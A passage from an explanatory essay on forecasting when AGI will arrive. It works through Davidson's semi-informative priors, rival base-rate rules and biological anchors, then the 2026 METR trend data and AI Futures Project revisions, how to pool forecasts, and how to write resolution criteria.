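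The chance that the next m trials all fail is again a product in which almost everything cancels. It comes to (1/f − 1 + n) / (1/f − 1 + n + m). Subtracting that from 1 gives

P(success in the next m trials after n failures) = m / (1/f − 1 + n + m)

For f = 1/300, n = 64 and m = 16, this is 16 / (299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or 4.2 per cent. Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's 16/81 again.

If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 71 failures by the start of 2027, with nine years left until 2036, and the formula gives 9/379, or 2.4 per cent. (Davidson is inconsistent about whether 2036 itself counts. Including it would make the answer 2.6 per cent.) The denominator is still 379 because each year that passes reduces m by one and increases n by one. The probability falls almost entirely because fewer years are left. The hazard rate has only fallen from 1 in 364 to 1 in 371, and a forecaster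 in 2027 who looked 16 years ahead, as Davidson did in 2020, would get 4.1 per cent.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from the start of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 11% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.0% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Near the bottom of the table, the answer is roughly f multiplied by the number of years left, because 64 years of failure barely change the estimate of someone who expected AGI to take a thousand. Davidson concludes that the long failure to build AGI is not a strong reason to think it unlikely soon. On his model, a forecast well below 5 per cent for 2036 has to come mainly from a belief, held before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. The failures do more to rule out very high forecasts.

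The formula also gives the median wait, m = 1/f − 1 + n, at which the chance of success reaches 50 per cent. For f = 1/300, the median is 299 years from the start of research, or another 363 years after 64 failures. The distribution has a long tail, with an 11 per cent chance, measured from the start of research, that AGI takes more than 2,500 years of effort.

The number of virtual successes, v, controls how much the forecaster learns from failure. If f is the first-trial probability, the hazard rate after n failures is 1 / (1/f + n/v). With f = 1/100 and 50 failed years, the estimate falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/105 with ten, and 1/600 with a tenth of one. Davidson finds the last two choices unreasonable. Ten would suit someone who had many close precedents and so a good idea of how hard AGI is, while a tenth would suit someone who thought AGI must be either very easy or extremely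 hard. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report, helped him connect v to the reference classes. When the classes give different rates, the forecaster should be less sure of the starting rate and use fewer virtual successes. Using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the forecast for f = 1/300 from 4.2 to 3.6 per cent.

The start date makes a similarly small difference unless it is very early. Starting in 2000 gives 4.8 per cent and starting in 1650 gives 2.3 per cent. Someone might argue for starting in 5000 BC because people already wanted to automate their work then, which would give 0.2 per cent if every year counted equally. When Davidson weights the years by technological progress, as he does for transformative technologies, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as only 139 trials and the forecast rises to 3.1 per cent.

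### A rule for when there is no starting rate

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, fix only one problem with the rule, which is that its answer depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit. In their example, a seismologist has watched a region for ten years without an earthquake and wants the chance of another quiet decade. If she treats the decade as one trial, Laplace's rule gives 2/3. Her assistant treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 11/21, or 52 per cent. The answers differ because, by choosing different trial lengths, they unwittingly assumed different chances of an earthquake before looking at the data.

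Sevilla and Erdil drop trials altogether and let events occur at an unknown average rate in continuous time. They then look for a prior on that rate that stays the same whether the forecaster measures time in days or decades. The only one that does is proportional to 1 divided by the rate. After S events in a period of length T, their recommended probability of no event in a further time t is

(1 + t/T)^−(S + 1)

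If the forecaster deliberately started the period at the first known event, that event carries no information and the exponent becomes −S. Both exponents include a virtual success like Laplace's. Sevilla and Erdil leave it out in an example from Chile, where the three latest earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more struck in 2010, 2014 and 2015. Setting aside the first gives them an exponent of −2 and a 62 per cent chance of another before 2030, compared with 76 per cent from Laplace's rule with monthly trials. Their recommended exponent of −3 would give 77 per cent. With a record of 14 earthquakes going back to 1906, their 62 per cent becomes 56 and Laplace's 76 becomes about 60. The gap narrows because the starting assumption matters less with more data.

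AGI has not yet been achieved, so S = 0 and the chance of success within t years is t / (T + t). With 64 years behind and 16 ahead, this is 16/80, or 20 per cent, the same as under Laplace's rule. From the start of 2027, with 71 years behind and 9 ahead, it is 9/80, or 11 per cent. The new rule's results no longer depend on the unit of time, but they are still optimistic. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge this and recommend a semi-informative prior when there is reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short.

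The two formulas differ only in that Davidson's denominator contains an extra 1/f − 1, which acts like 299 years of failure before the research began. With a record of many thousands of years, the two methods would give nearly the same result. The actual record is only 64 years long, so the extra term affects the result more than the record does.

Without the extra term, the time-invariant rule gives a poor forecast for a new building. The rule puts the chance of an event at 50 per cent over a period equal to the wait so far, so a building that has stood for a month has even odds of demolition within another month. Most buildings last for decades, and the forecast should start from that fact. Davidson uses this example to warn against the common argument that something which has lasted Y years will probably last about another Y. The time-invariant rule is better suited to events such as earthquakes,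 where there is a record to count and no strong reason to expect a particular rate.

### Counting research and computing power

A calendar year may be a poor measure of effort for a field that is growing quickly. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1 per cent increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He uses percentages because research usually has diminishing returns, and because his uncertainty about the effort required spans several orders of magnitude. If he treated each researcher-year as a trial instead, the field's rapid growth would concentrate most of the probability in about 20 years, which he thinks is far too confident.

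He then needs a first-trial probability for the new unit. His figure of 1/300 a year came from research fields in general, so he assumes it describes a field growing at a typical rate. He takes that rate to be 4.3 per cent a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers between 1930 and 2014. He uses 11 per cent for AI, based on the growth in peer-reviewed papers.

At these rates, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 failed years therefore count as 160, and the 16 years ahead count as 40. The formula then gives 40 / (299 + 160 + 40), or 8.0 per cent, and Davidson's exact calculation gives 7.9. The extra failures lower the forecast, but the extra chances raise it by more, because the 299 imaginary failures make up most of the denominator. If growth is steady, the forecast never exceeds 20 per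 cent, however fast the growth, because the 16 years ahead always contain 16/80 of all the trials from 1956 to the end of the forecast period.

The doubling from 4 to 8 per cent depends on how fast AI is growing compared with a typical field, which is uncertain. Estimates of AI's growth from different sources range from 3 to 21 per cent a year, which gives forecasts from 3.2 to 11 per cent. If the typical field grows at 8.6 per cent a year instead of 4.3, the forecast is 5.1 per cent.

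Davidson's third kind of trial is a 1 per cent increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop a single AI system. Between 1956 and 2020, the price of computation fell by a factor of 100 billion, and spending on the largest system rose from a notional $1 to about $4.6 million for the language model GPT-3. He expected the price to fall another hundredfold by 2036, and assumed spending that year of $100 million in his low case and $100 billion in his high case. These numbers date from 2020, so anyone rerunning the model should replace them first.

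To convert computing power into research, he assumes that doubling all past research does as much for AI as doubling the computing power five times. He bases the figure on OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for one image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years. On this assumption, if spending is low, the 16 years to 2036 contain as many trials as about 36 ordinary years, and the forecast is 7 per cent. If spending is high, they contain as many as about 69, and the forecast is roughly 12 per cent.

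Davidson raises his central figure based on computing power to 15 per cent after adding some guesses from biology. One is that AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by the time a single system uses as much computation as all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. Most of the increase comes from starting the count later, once the largest systems used about as much computation as a human brain does in two weeks, which leaves out nearly all the failures. He doesn't literally believe these guesses, so the 15 per cent is the least secure of his central figures.

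| Kind of trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

### Combining the models

Davidson can't tell which kind of trial is right, so he gives each a weight and averages the results. He also puts some weight on AGI being impossible. Without that weight, the model implies that enough effort is certain to produce AGI eventually. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* describes how Haldane, a biologist, had earlier changed Laplace's rule in a similar way, by giving a positive probability to the hypothesis that a pattern holds without exception.

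| | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a late start | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
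| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

Davidson chose the weights by intuition. They describe his confidence in each model before the research began, so he has to update them for the failures since. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, multiplies each model's weight by the probability of what happened under that model, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

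Suppose a forecaster counts each year as a trial and gives equal weight to two models, one with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and the other with 1/1,000. The chance of 64 straight failures is 99/163, or 61 per cent, under the first model and 999/1,063, or 94 per cent, under the second. The forecaster multiplies each model's starting weight by its chance of 64 failures, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives the first model 39 per cent of the weight and the second 61 per cent. The probability of success by 2036 is 8.9 per cent under the first model and 1.5 per cent under the second, so the weighted average is 4.4 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent under equal weights.

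The hypothesis that AGI is impossible gains weight in the same way with each year that passes without AGI, because it implies that failure is certain. If it starts with a weight of 20 per cent alongside a model with f = 1/300, its weight grows to 23 per cent by 2020, and including it reduces the forecast from 4.2 to 3.2 per cent. With f = 1/10, its weight grows to 67 per cent. Davidson thinks it absurd to be that confident that AGI is impossible after 64 years without it, and he takes this as a strong reason to keep f below 1/20.

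The same updating continues after 2020. Davidson calculated that if there was still no AGI by 2025, his central forecast for AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0 to 4.6 per cent. Losing five of the 16 years would alone lower it only to about 5.5 per cent. The rest of the fall comes at least partly from the weights, which keep shifting away from the models that gave AGI the best chance of arriving early. He offered the lower figure in 2021 to readers who thought they could already rule out AGI in the next few years. Those years have now passed, so it is the better figure to quote, though it still leaves out evidence about what AI systems can do.

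Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to the model, gives the central forecast as about 11 per cent by 2050, with the median later than 2100. It mistakenly lists the best-guess first-trial probability as 4 per cent. The first-trial probability is 1/300, and 4 per cent is the resulting forecast for 2036. Anyone who rebuilt the model with 4 per cent as the input would get a 2036 forecast of 15 per cent.

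### Objections to the model

Research isn't a series of independent lottery draws. Scientists build on earlier results, and AGI could not have arrived in 1957 however lucky they were, yet the model makes the first year the likeliest of all. Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic and argues in an appendix that it does little harm. Forget the trials, he suggests, and look only at the probability that the inputs assign to each possible amount of effort. With one virtual success, and writing b for 1/f − 1, the probability that AGI first arrives on trial n is

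b / ((b + n − 1)(b + n))

This curve is a beta-geometric distribution. The forecaster can treat it as a direct statement of belief about how much effort AGI needs, and ask whether another reasonable curve would give a very different answer. Davidson expects the answers to differ by less than a factor of two if the forecaster's views about AGI's difficulty and the growth of research stay the same.

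He tests this with a model in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. To make the comparison fair, he keeps the chance of AGI in the first 100 years fixed. AGI becomes much less likely in the early years, as it should, and the probability moves to later years. The forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2 per cent to 5.4 per cent with two achievements and to 6.9 per cent with a hundred. When the achievements must come one after another, simulations agree with the simple model to within about a factor of two after 50 years.

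However, the models agree only when the forecaster doesn't know how much work remains. They use only the fact that AGI is unfinished, so a single step may remain. Evidence that five hard steps remained would make the probability much lower, and evidence that the last step was nearly done would make it higher. Davidson deliberately leaves such evidence out and admits that his argument isn't watertight. He also says that the curves are unsuitable if the forecaster is confident of a latest possible date, because they would then put too much of the probability at the beginning.

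The complaint that the first-trial probability is subjective is harder to answer. Moving it across Davidson's preferred range, from 1/1,000 to 1/100, changes the calendar-year forecast sixfold, while any plausible change to the virtual successes or the start date matters far less. He agrees that it is the most important and least certain input, and calls all his arguments for it fairly weak. He replies that several weak arguments from different reference classes can still narrow the range, and that readers who disagree can enter their own numbers in an online tool. That is a fair defence of the method, but it gives no reason to prefer 8 per cent to 3 per cent. The judgement is also too coarse to reflect small changes in the milestone. A slightly easier definition of AGI should give a slightly higher probability, but a forecaster choosing between 1/300 and 1/200 by intuition cannot make that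 adjustment.

The academic reviewers Hájek and Strasser thought that a central estimate of 7.3 per cent was much too precise for such vague inputs, and they wanted a wider range. Davidson presents his result as 8 per cent and says that only the first digit is meaningful, but his range of 1 to 18 per cent is still a range of his own judgements. Another reviewer objected to using a single probability at all, because it doesn't show how confident the forecaster is in it. The mixture of models only partly answers this objection, because it tracks rival views while the weights are being updated but then averages them into one figure that doesn't show how far apart they were. Robin Hanson's *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) opens with a complaint about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions through the text, so that readers have to search for them.

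Testing the method on past technologies would help more than further argument about the inputs. Davidson proposes collecting the developments that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, applying the method to each, and checking whether about a tenth of those given a 10 per cent chance arrived. He had not run this test when he published the report.

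## How are base rates adjusted for what is known about AI?

Davidson's prior deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do. Most forecasters want to use that information, so they need a way to add it to the base rate without counting the same fact twice.

### Updating in odds

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here in terms of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The update is then a single multiplication:

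odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the milestone is near, divided by the probability of seeing it if the milestone is not near. A forecaster who starts from a 4 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, Davidson's calendar-year figure, has odds of 4 to 96, or 0.042. If a piece of evidence is five times more likely if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't, the odds rise to 0.208. Dividing 0.208 by 1.208 gives a probability of 17 per cent.

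The likelihood ratio of five is hard to justify, because even impressive evidence can have a ratio close to 1. Leading benchmarks tend to be beaten quickly anyway, so a forecaster might give a particular test a 90 per cent chance of being beaten if AGI is near and 60 per cent if it isn't. The ratio is then 1.5, and an AI system beating that test would raise the forecast from 4 per cent to only 6.

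Now suppose the forecaster finds a second piece of evidence that, taken alone, is also five times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not. Multiplying the odds by five again gives 1.04, or a probability of 51 per cent. This is correct only if, once we know whether AGI is near, knowing the first piece would not help to predict the second. If the second repeats the first, as when two newspapers report the same test score, its ratio is 1 and the forecast stays at 17 per cent. If the two partly overlap, the ratio might be 2, which gives 29 per cent.

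Forecasters can easily count growth in computing power twice. Davidson's 15 per cent for 2036, which is based on computing power, already includes the growth he expects. A forecaster who starts from that figure and multiplies the odds by five because computing power is growing quickly gets 47 per cent. Without other evidence, the forecast should have stayed at 15 per cent. To avoid double counting, a forecaster can either start from a base rate based on calendar years and treat computing power as evidence, or start from the computing-power figure and adjust only for other evidence.

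### Biological anchors

Forecasters who take the inside view of AI mostly use the same few inputs: how fast computing power and research effort are growing, how fast models are improving, how much capability or computing power the milestone requires, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A simple forecast divides the remaining gap in capability or computing power by the rate of progress, but that rate changes as AI speeds up research.

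The best-known early model of this kind was the biological anchors report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. According to a review of AI forecasts by Epoch AI, Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, based on several biological comparisons, or anchors. One anchor was the computation that a human brain performs over a lifetime, and another was all the computation that evolution performed to produce the brain. Others assumed a model about as large as the brain or the genome, and for these she also had to estimate how much thinking the model would do at each step.

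The requirements ranged from about 10^24 operations, at the low end of the lifetime anchor, to 10^52 for the evolution anchor. Cotra weighted the anchors to produce a probability distribution over the computation required. She then used trends in algorithmic efficiency, hardware prices and willingness to spend to project how much computation a developer could afford in each future year. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is roughly the probability that a developer can afford the required computation by then. This gave 8 per cent by 2030 and 47 per cent by 2050, with a median of 2052.

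The forecast depends heavily on the weights given to the anchors. Even if the computation a developer could afford grew tenfold every year, it would reach the highest requirement 28 years after the lowest. Biological comparisons also can't establish that a developer with enough computing power will know how to build transformative AI with it.

Two years later, Cotra moved her median to 2040. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, and now thought it more likely that scaling up existing methods would be enough. Epoch AI points out that she was still using the same model. How much other people should change their forecasts in response therefore depends on how much they trust the model and whether they had already taken her new evidence into account. Sarma and colleagues report that later analyses, which put newer trend data into such models, give central estimates around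 2030.

A 2023 model by Davidson adds the effect of AI on AI research. In the model, even partial automation speeds up the work that leads to further automation, so under a wide range of assumptions AI could go from slightly helping researchers to replacing them within a few years. This effect is central to the forecasts of 2026.

### Which part of a trend to extend

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the capability trend that forecasters use most for coding. The trend tracks time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The best 80 per cent time horizon reached three hours in April 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Reaching 40 hours, a working week, takes log2(40/3), or about 3.7 doublings. That would take about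 26 months, until June 2028, if each doubling takes seven months, or about 15 months, until July 2027, if each takes four.

Both doubling times come from the same series of models, and they differ because the trend starts at a different date in each. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives doubling times for several starting dates. These are for the 50 per cent horizon, so the last column assumes that the 80 per cent horizon grows at the same rate.

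| Models included | Doubling time | Time from 3 hours to 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 24 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 16 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 11 months |

The starting date of a trend determines its reference class, because it settles which past months are similar enough to the coming ones to be informative. The long window contains more models, but many were built by methods that developers no longer rely on. The short window reflects current methods but has fewer models, and its starting date is suspect because a forecaster who begins the trend where the line visibly steepens has chosen the class after seeing the outcomes.

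Forecasters disagreed in 2025 about the faster trend since 2024. Todd recalls that early in the year it was unclear whether the trend would continue or revert to the mean. Reversion was reasonable to expect because a fast stretch picked out of a long series is often partly luck. The case for continuation was that the methods behind the gains, such as reinforcement learning and giving models more time to think, showed no sign of reaching their limits. Some people even saw the change as weak evidence that the trend itself was accelerating.

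Todd's own forecasts were often halfway between the two trends, and the faster trend held. He would have learned this fairly soon whatever he had assumed, because over a year a four-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 8 and a seven-month one by only 3.3.

Averaging the two trends also obscures what the forecaster believes. A doubling time of 5.5 months would put the 40-hour horizon 21 months away, in early 2028, a date that matches neither trend. It is better to keep both trends, give each a probability, and update those probabilities whenever METR tests a new model.

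### The AI Futures Project's revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes a forecasting model and logs its changes. The model's original milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The 2026 log begins with *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), followed by *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and, in November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

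| Date | What changed | Reason | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Doubling time of the METR horizon: from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland) | METR's new test version showed a faster trend, new models stayed on it, and the authors reanalysed older data | With the change below, the median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Lifland) |
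| April | 80% horizon required for the Automated Coder: from 3 years to 1 (Kokotajlo only) | The "impressiveness" of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic | Included above |
| August | Two more ways of dating the Automated Coder: speed-up of engineers, and revenue | Nobody knows which time horizon the milestone corresponds to | Slightly earlier |
| November | Model restricted to runs in which AI has already sped up progress 1.7-fold | METR's investigation of Anthropic | A different milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, became likely in 2027 |

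The April entry is a good example of a logged revision because outsiders can check its parts. Cutting the required horizon from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, which shortens the forecast by roughly six months at Kokotajlo's new rate of four months per doubling. Each remaining doubling also takes six weeks less. The old median of 5.5 months was midway between the seven-month and four-month trends, so the revision replaced a compromise with the faster trend.

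Some of the evidence in the log may also overlap. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the new models that confirmed the fast trend, and it was also Kokotajlo's reason for lowering the requirement. Using it for both is legitimate if he learned something from his experience of the model that its measured horizon did not capture. If he was impressed because it could complete long tasks, he adjusted his forecast twice for the same fact.

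In August the authors added a method based on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This gives a date around May 2028.

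The present uplift is hard to measure. Surveys at Anthropic suggested that it rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If the starting uplift is 1.04 instead of 2 and everything else is unchanged, the date moves to 2030.

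The uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three methods estimate the capability level at which the Automated Coder arrives and then use the same projection of AI progress to estimate when models will reach it. An error in the projection would shift all three dates together. The same people also chose the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project admits that their existing views may have subconsciously biased their choices. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his inputs.

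Lifland and Halstead then adjusted the model's output by judgement. Lifland pushed his dates later to allow for shortages of training data and unknown mistakes in the model. Halstead thought the model's 70 per cent probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too high and lowered it to 60 per cent. These corrections are sensible, and readers can remove them because they are stated separately.

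### The November update

The largest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI.

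Lifland and his co-authors took this to mean that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive. They then discarded every simulated future that did not match the speed-up. In the remaining runs, the median date was February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

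All the authors now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo previously gave it a 50 per cent chance before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. The milestone is harder to reach than the Automated Coder, so the November dates don't continue the April series.

Discarding the runs that don't match is a Bayesian update that treats the 1.7 as certain, but METR thought the overall acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If it were 1.3, and AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, the AI-driven speed-up would be about 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year.

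The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how much trust in METR's report the update requires. Suppose someone gives a 1.7-fold speed-up a 4 per cent chance, and thinks METR is five times likelier to report one if it is real than if it isn't. After reading the report, that person should give the speed-up only a 17 per cent chance. Getting above 50 per cent takes a likelihood ratio of more than 24. The authors could answer that a model under which the report was so surprising was probably wrong, and that nobody should hold firmly to its 4 per cent. That is a strong reply, but it also counts against using the rest of the model to date the next milestone. The authors looked for the model's mistakes and reached no firm conclusion.

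METR's estimate also depends on the choice of trend window. Its baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, a return to normal growth would look like acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

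Outsiders can't easily settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much". Cotra, who now works at METR, argued for shorter timelines based on such evidence but agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better data.

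Much of the evidence was also less new than the reaction suggested. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), points out that Anthropic's own documents had already reported speed-ups of at least 1.5 and then 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Anyone who had believed the earlier documents should have updated only on the difference and on any added confidence from an outside team's check. Mowshowitz changed his own forecast only slightly, and thought that people making major changes were correcting an earlier mistake.

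### Weighting models and pooling judgements

The AI Futures Project mostly refines one model, while Epoch AI's review collected ten forecasts and asked eight staff members how much they trusted each. The forecasts are old (the one from the forecasting platform Metaculus is from October 2022), so the table is useful for its method rather than its predicted dates.

| Forecast | Average weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | Median |
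|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 8% | 47% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative prior | 0.28 | 6% | 11% | after 2100 |
| Changes of growth mode, after Hanson | 0.16 | 3% | 8% | after 2100 |
| Count of research insights still needed | 0.03 | 4% | 8% | after 3000 |
| Simulation of a human brain | 0.03 | 1% | 25% | 2064 |
| **Models combined** | | **8%** | **27%** | **2089** |
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 28% | 60% | 2043 |
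| Metaculus | 0.23 | 29% | 63% | 2039 |
| Cotra's revised forecast | 0.17 | 15% | 60% | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 24% | 44% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers, 2022 | 0.08 | 12% | 40% | 2059 |
| **Judgements combined** | | **25%** | **57%** | **2045** |

Epoch AI fitted a smooth curve to each forecast before combining them, so the combined rows differ slightly from the result of combining the other rows directly.

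It used one method to combine the models in the table and another to combine the judgements. The models start from rival assumptions, so it took a weighted average, treating each weight as the probability that the model's assumptions are right. The judgements already reflect everything the forecasters know, so it took the geometric mean of their odds. The choice of method matters when forecasts are far apart. For forecasts of 1 per cent and 50 per cent, the simple average is 25.5 per cent and the geometric mean of the odds gives 9 per cent.

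Explicit weights show where people disagree. One staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83 and another gave them 0.14. Applied to the published figures, the first person's weights put the chance by 2050 at about 41 per cent and the second person's put it at about 16 per cent, even if both accept every model's arithmetic. Weighted averages are also affected by overlap between models, since Davidson's computing-power estimate uses a guess about evolution that is also one of Cotra's anchors. This overlap distorts an average much less than it would distort the result of multiplying the models' odds.

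Samotsvety is a team of forecasters selected for strong results on Metaculus and in forecasting contests. Eight members each gave probabilities, without a shared model, for when an AI could pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell the AI from a person in the top 5 per cent who can consult experts. Epoch AI's staff gave Samotsvety the most weight among the judgements because they trusted the team's forecasting ability.

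Good forecasters can use evidence that no model includes, such as the feeling that a new system is qualitatively better, but nobody else can see what they took into account. Samotsvety's median had moved much earlier since its previous forecast, and Epoch AI reports that a large part of the reason was a shift from outside-view models to inside-view ones. The median moved as much because the team weighted the two kinds of model differently as because of new facts, but its published probabilities don't show how much weight each kind received.

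The odds form can recover part of what is missing. Davidson's prior gives 11 per cent by 2050 and Samotsvety gives 60 per cent, so Samotsvety's members were reasoning as if they had evidence about 12 times more likely if the milestone arrives by then than if it doesn't. The comparison is rough because the milestones differ, but it gives critics a specific claim about the evidence to dispute, which the 60 per cent alone does not. Samotsvety's members had probably read the models, so averaging their forecast with the models again risks counting the same evidence twice.

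### How far to move from the base rate

Moving from 4 per cent to above 50 per cent takes a combined likelihood ratio of just over 24. Five independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 2 each would be enough, giving 57 per cent. The base rate is also a weak starting point, because reasonable choices of the first-trial probability change it sixfold. The models that forecast the latest dates do so because their distributions have long tails. Epoch AI thinks these tails mostly represent futures in which AI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs. Each year in which existing methods keep working makes those futures less likely, but a base rate that counts only years of failure doesn't include this evidence.

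The case for staying closer to the base rate is that little of the evidence about AI is independent. Time horizons, benchmark indices, revenue and employee surveys mostly describe the same few companies and often the same models, and the tests share a bias towards tasks that a program can grade. Kahneman and Tversky's correction towards the class mean also supports staying closer, since nobody has a record of predicting AGI correctly. Detailed reasons for treating AI as an exception may also be wrong, as the Edinburgh tram team's were about its own project.

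Mowshowitz raises a practical objection in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), arguing that when growth is exponential, small differences in how fast it accelerates lead to large differences in when things happen. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline, but he also thinks that anyone who gives it no real chance is clearly mistaken.

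The evidence supports a large departure from the base rate for the automation of coding and AI research, because the measured trends are in the same kind of work as the milestone and have continued when many forecasters expected them to slow. The November forecasts go further than this evidence comfortably supports, because they depend heavily on a single, largely redacted estimate.

The departure from the base rate should be smaller for transformative AI, because economic effects lag behind capability. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that there have been none.

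## How are resolution criteria fixed so that a forecast can be judged?

The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions in public every autumn, but he did not define AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will anyone grade the AGI 2027 prediction?"), argues that the missing definition makes this the only one of the nine that nobody can grade. At the end of 2027, one reader could say AGI is already here and another that it is far off, and neither could prove the other wrong.

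Benaich had done better a year earlier, when he predicted that shopping by AI agents would take off and attached figures to the prediction, including 5 per cent of large retailers' online sales. Agents did start to buy things for people, but sales fell well short, so he marked the prediction as a miss. His figures were resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether and when a forecast event has happened.

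### Turning "AGI by 2030" into a question

The table below gives an example clause for each part of a usable question. Another author could reasonably choose different numbers.

| Part | What it settles | A clause for "AGI by 2030" |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What has to happen | A developer sells access to a single AI system that can do the work of professionals who work at a computer |
| Threshold | How good is good enough | In each of 50 occupations listed in advance, graders who don't know who did the work rate the system at least as highly as a typical professional on 90% of sampled tasks, at no greater cost |
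| Deadline | When it has to happen | The system does the work by 31 December 2030, and the results appear by 30 June 2031 |
| Evidence source | What counts as proof | A published test by an organisation with no financial stake in the developer |
| Judge | Who rules on disputes | Three people, named when the question opens, decide by majority |
| Fallback | What happens if the source or a judge is missing | Without a test, the judges decide from public evidence whether the system would have passed; if a judge leaves, the other two pick a replacement |
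| Conditions | When the forecast is void | A government halts the training of larger models for six months or more before the deadline |

"By 2030" needs an exact date because it can mean before 2030 starts or before it ends, and AI can change a lot in a year. The deadline for the results is later than the deadline for the work because grading 50 occupations would take months. The criterion includes the word "single" so that a developer can't count 50 specialised programs as one system.

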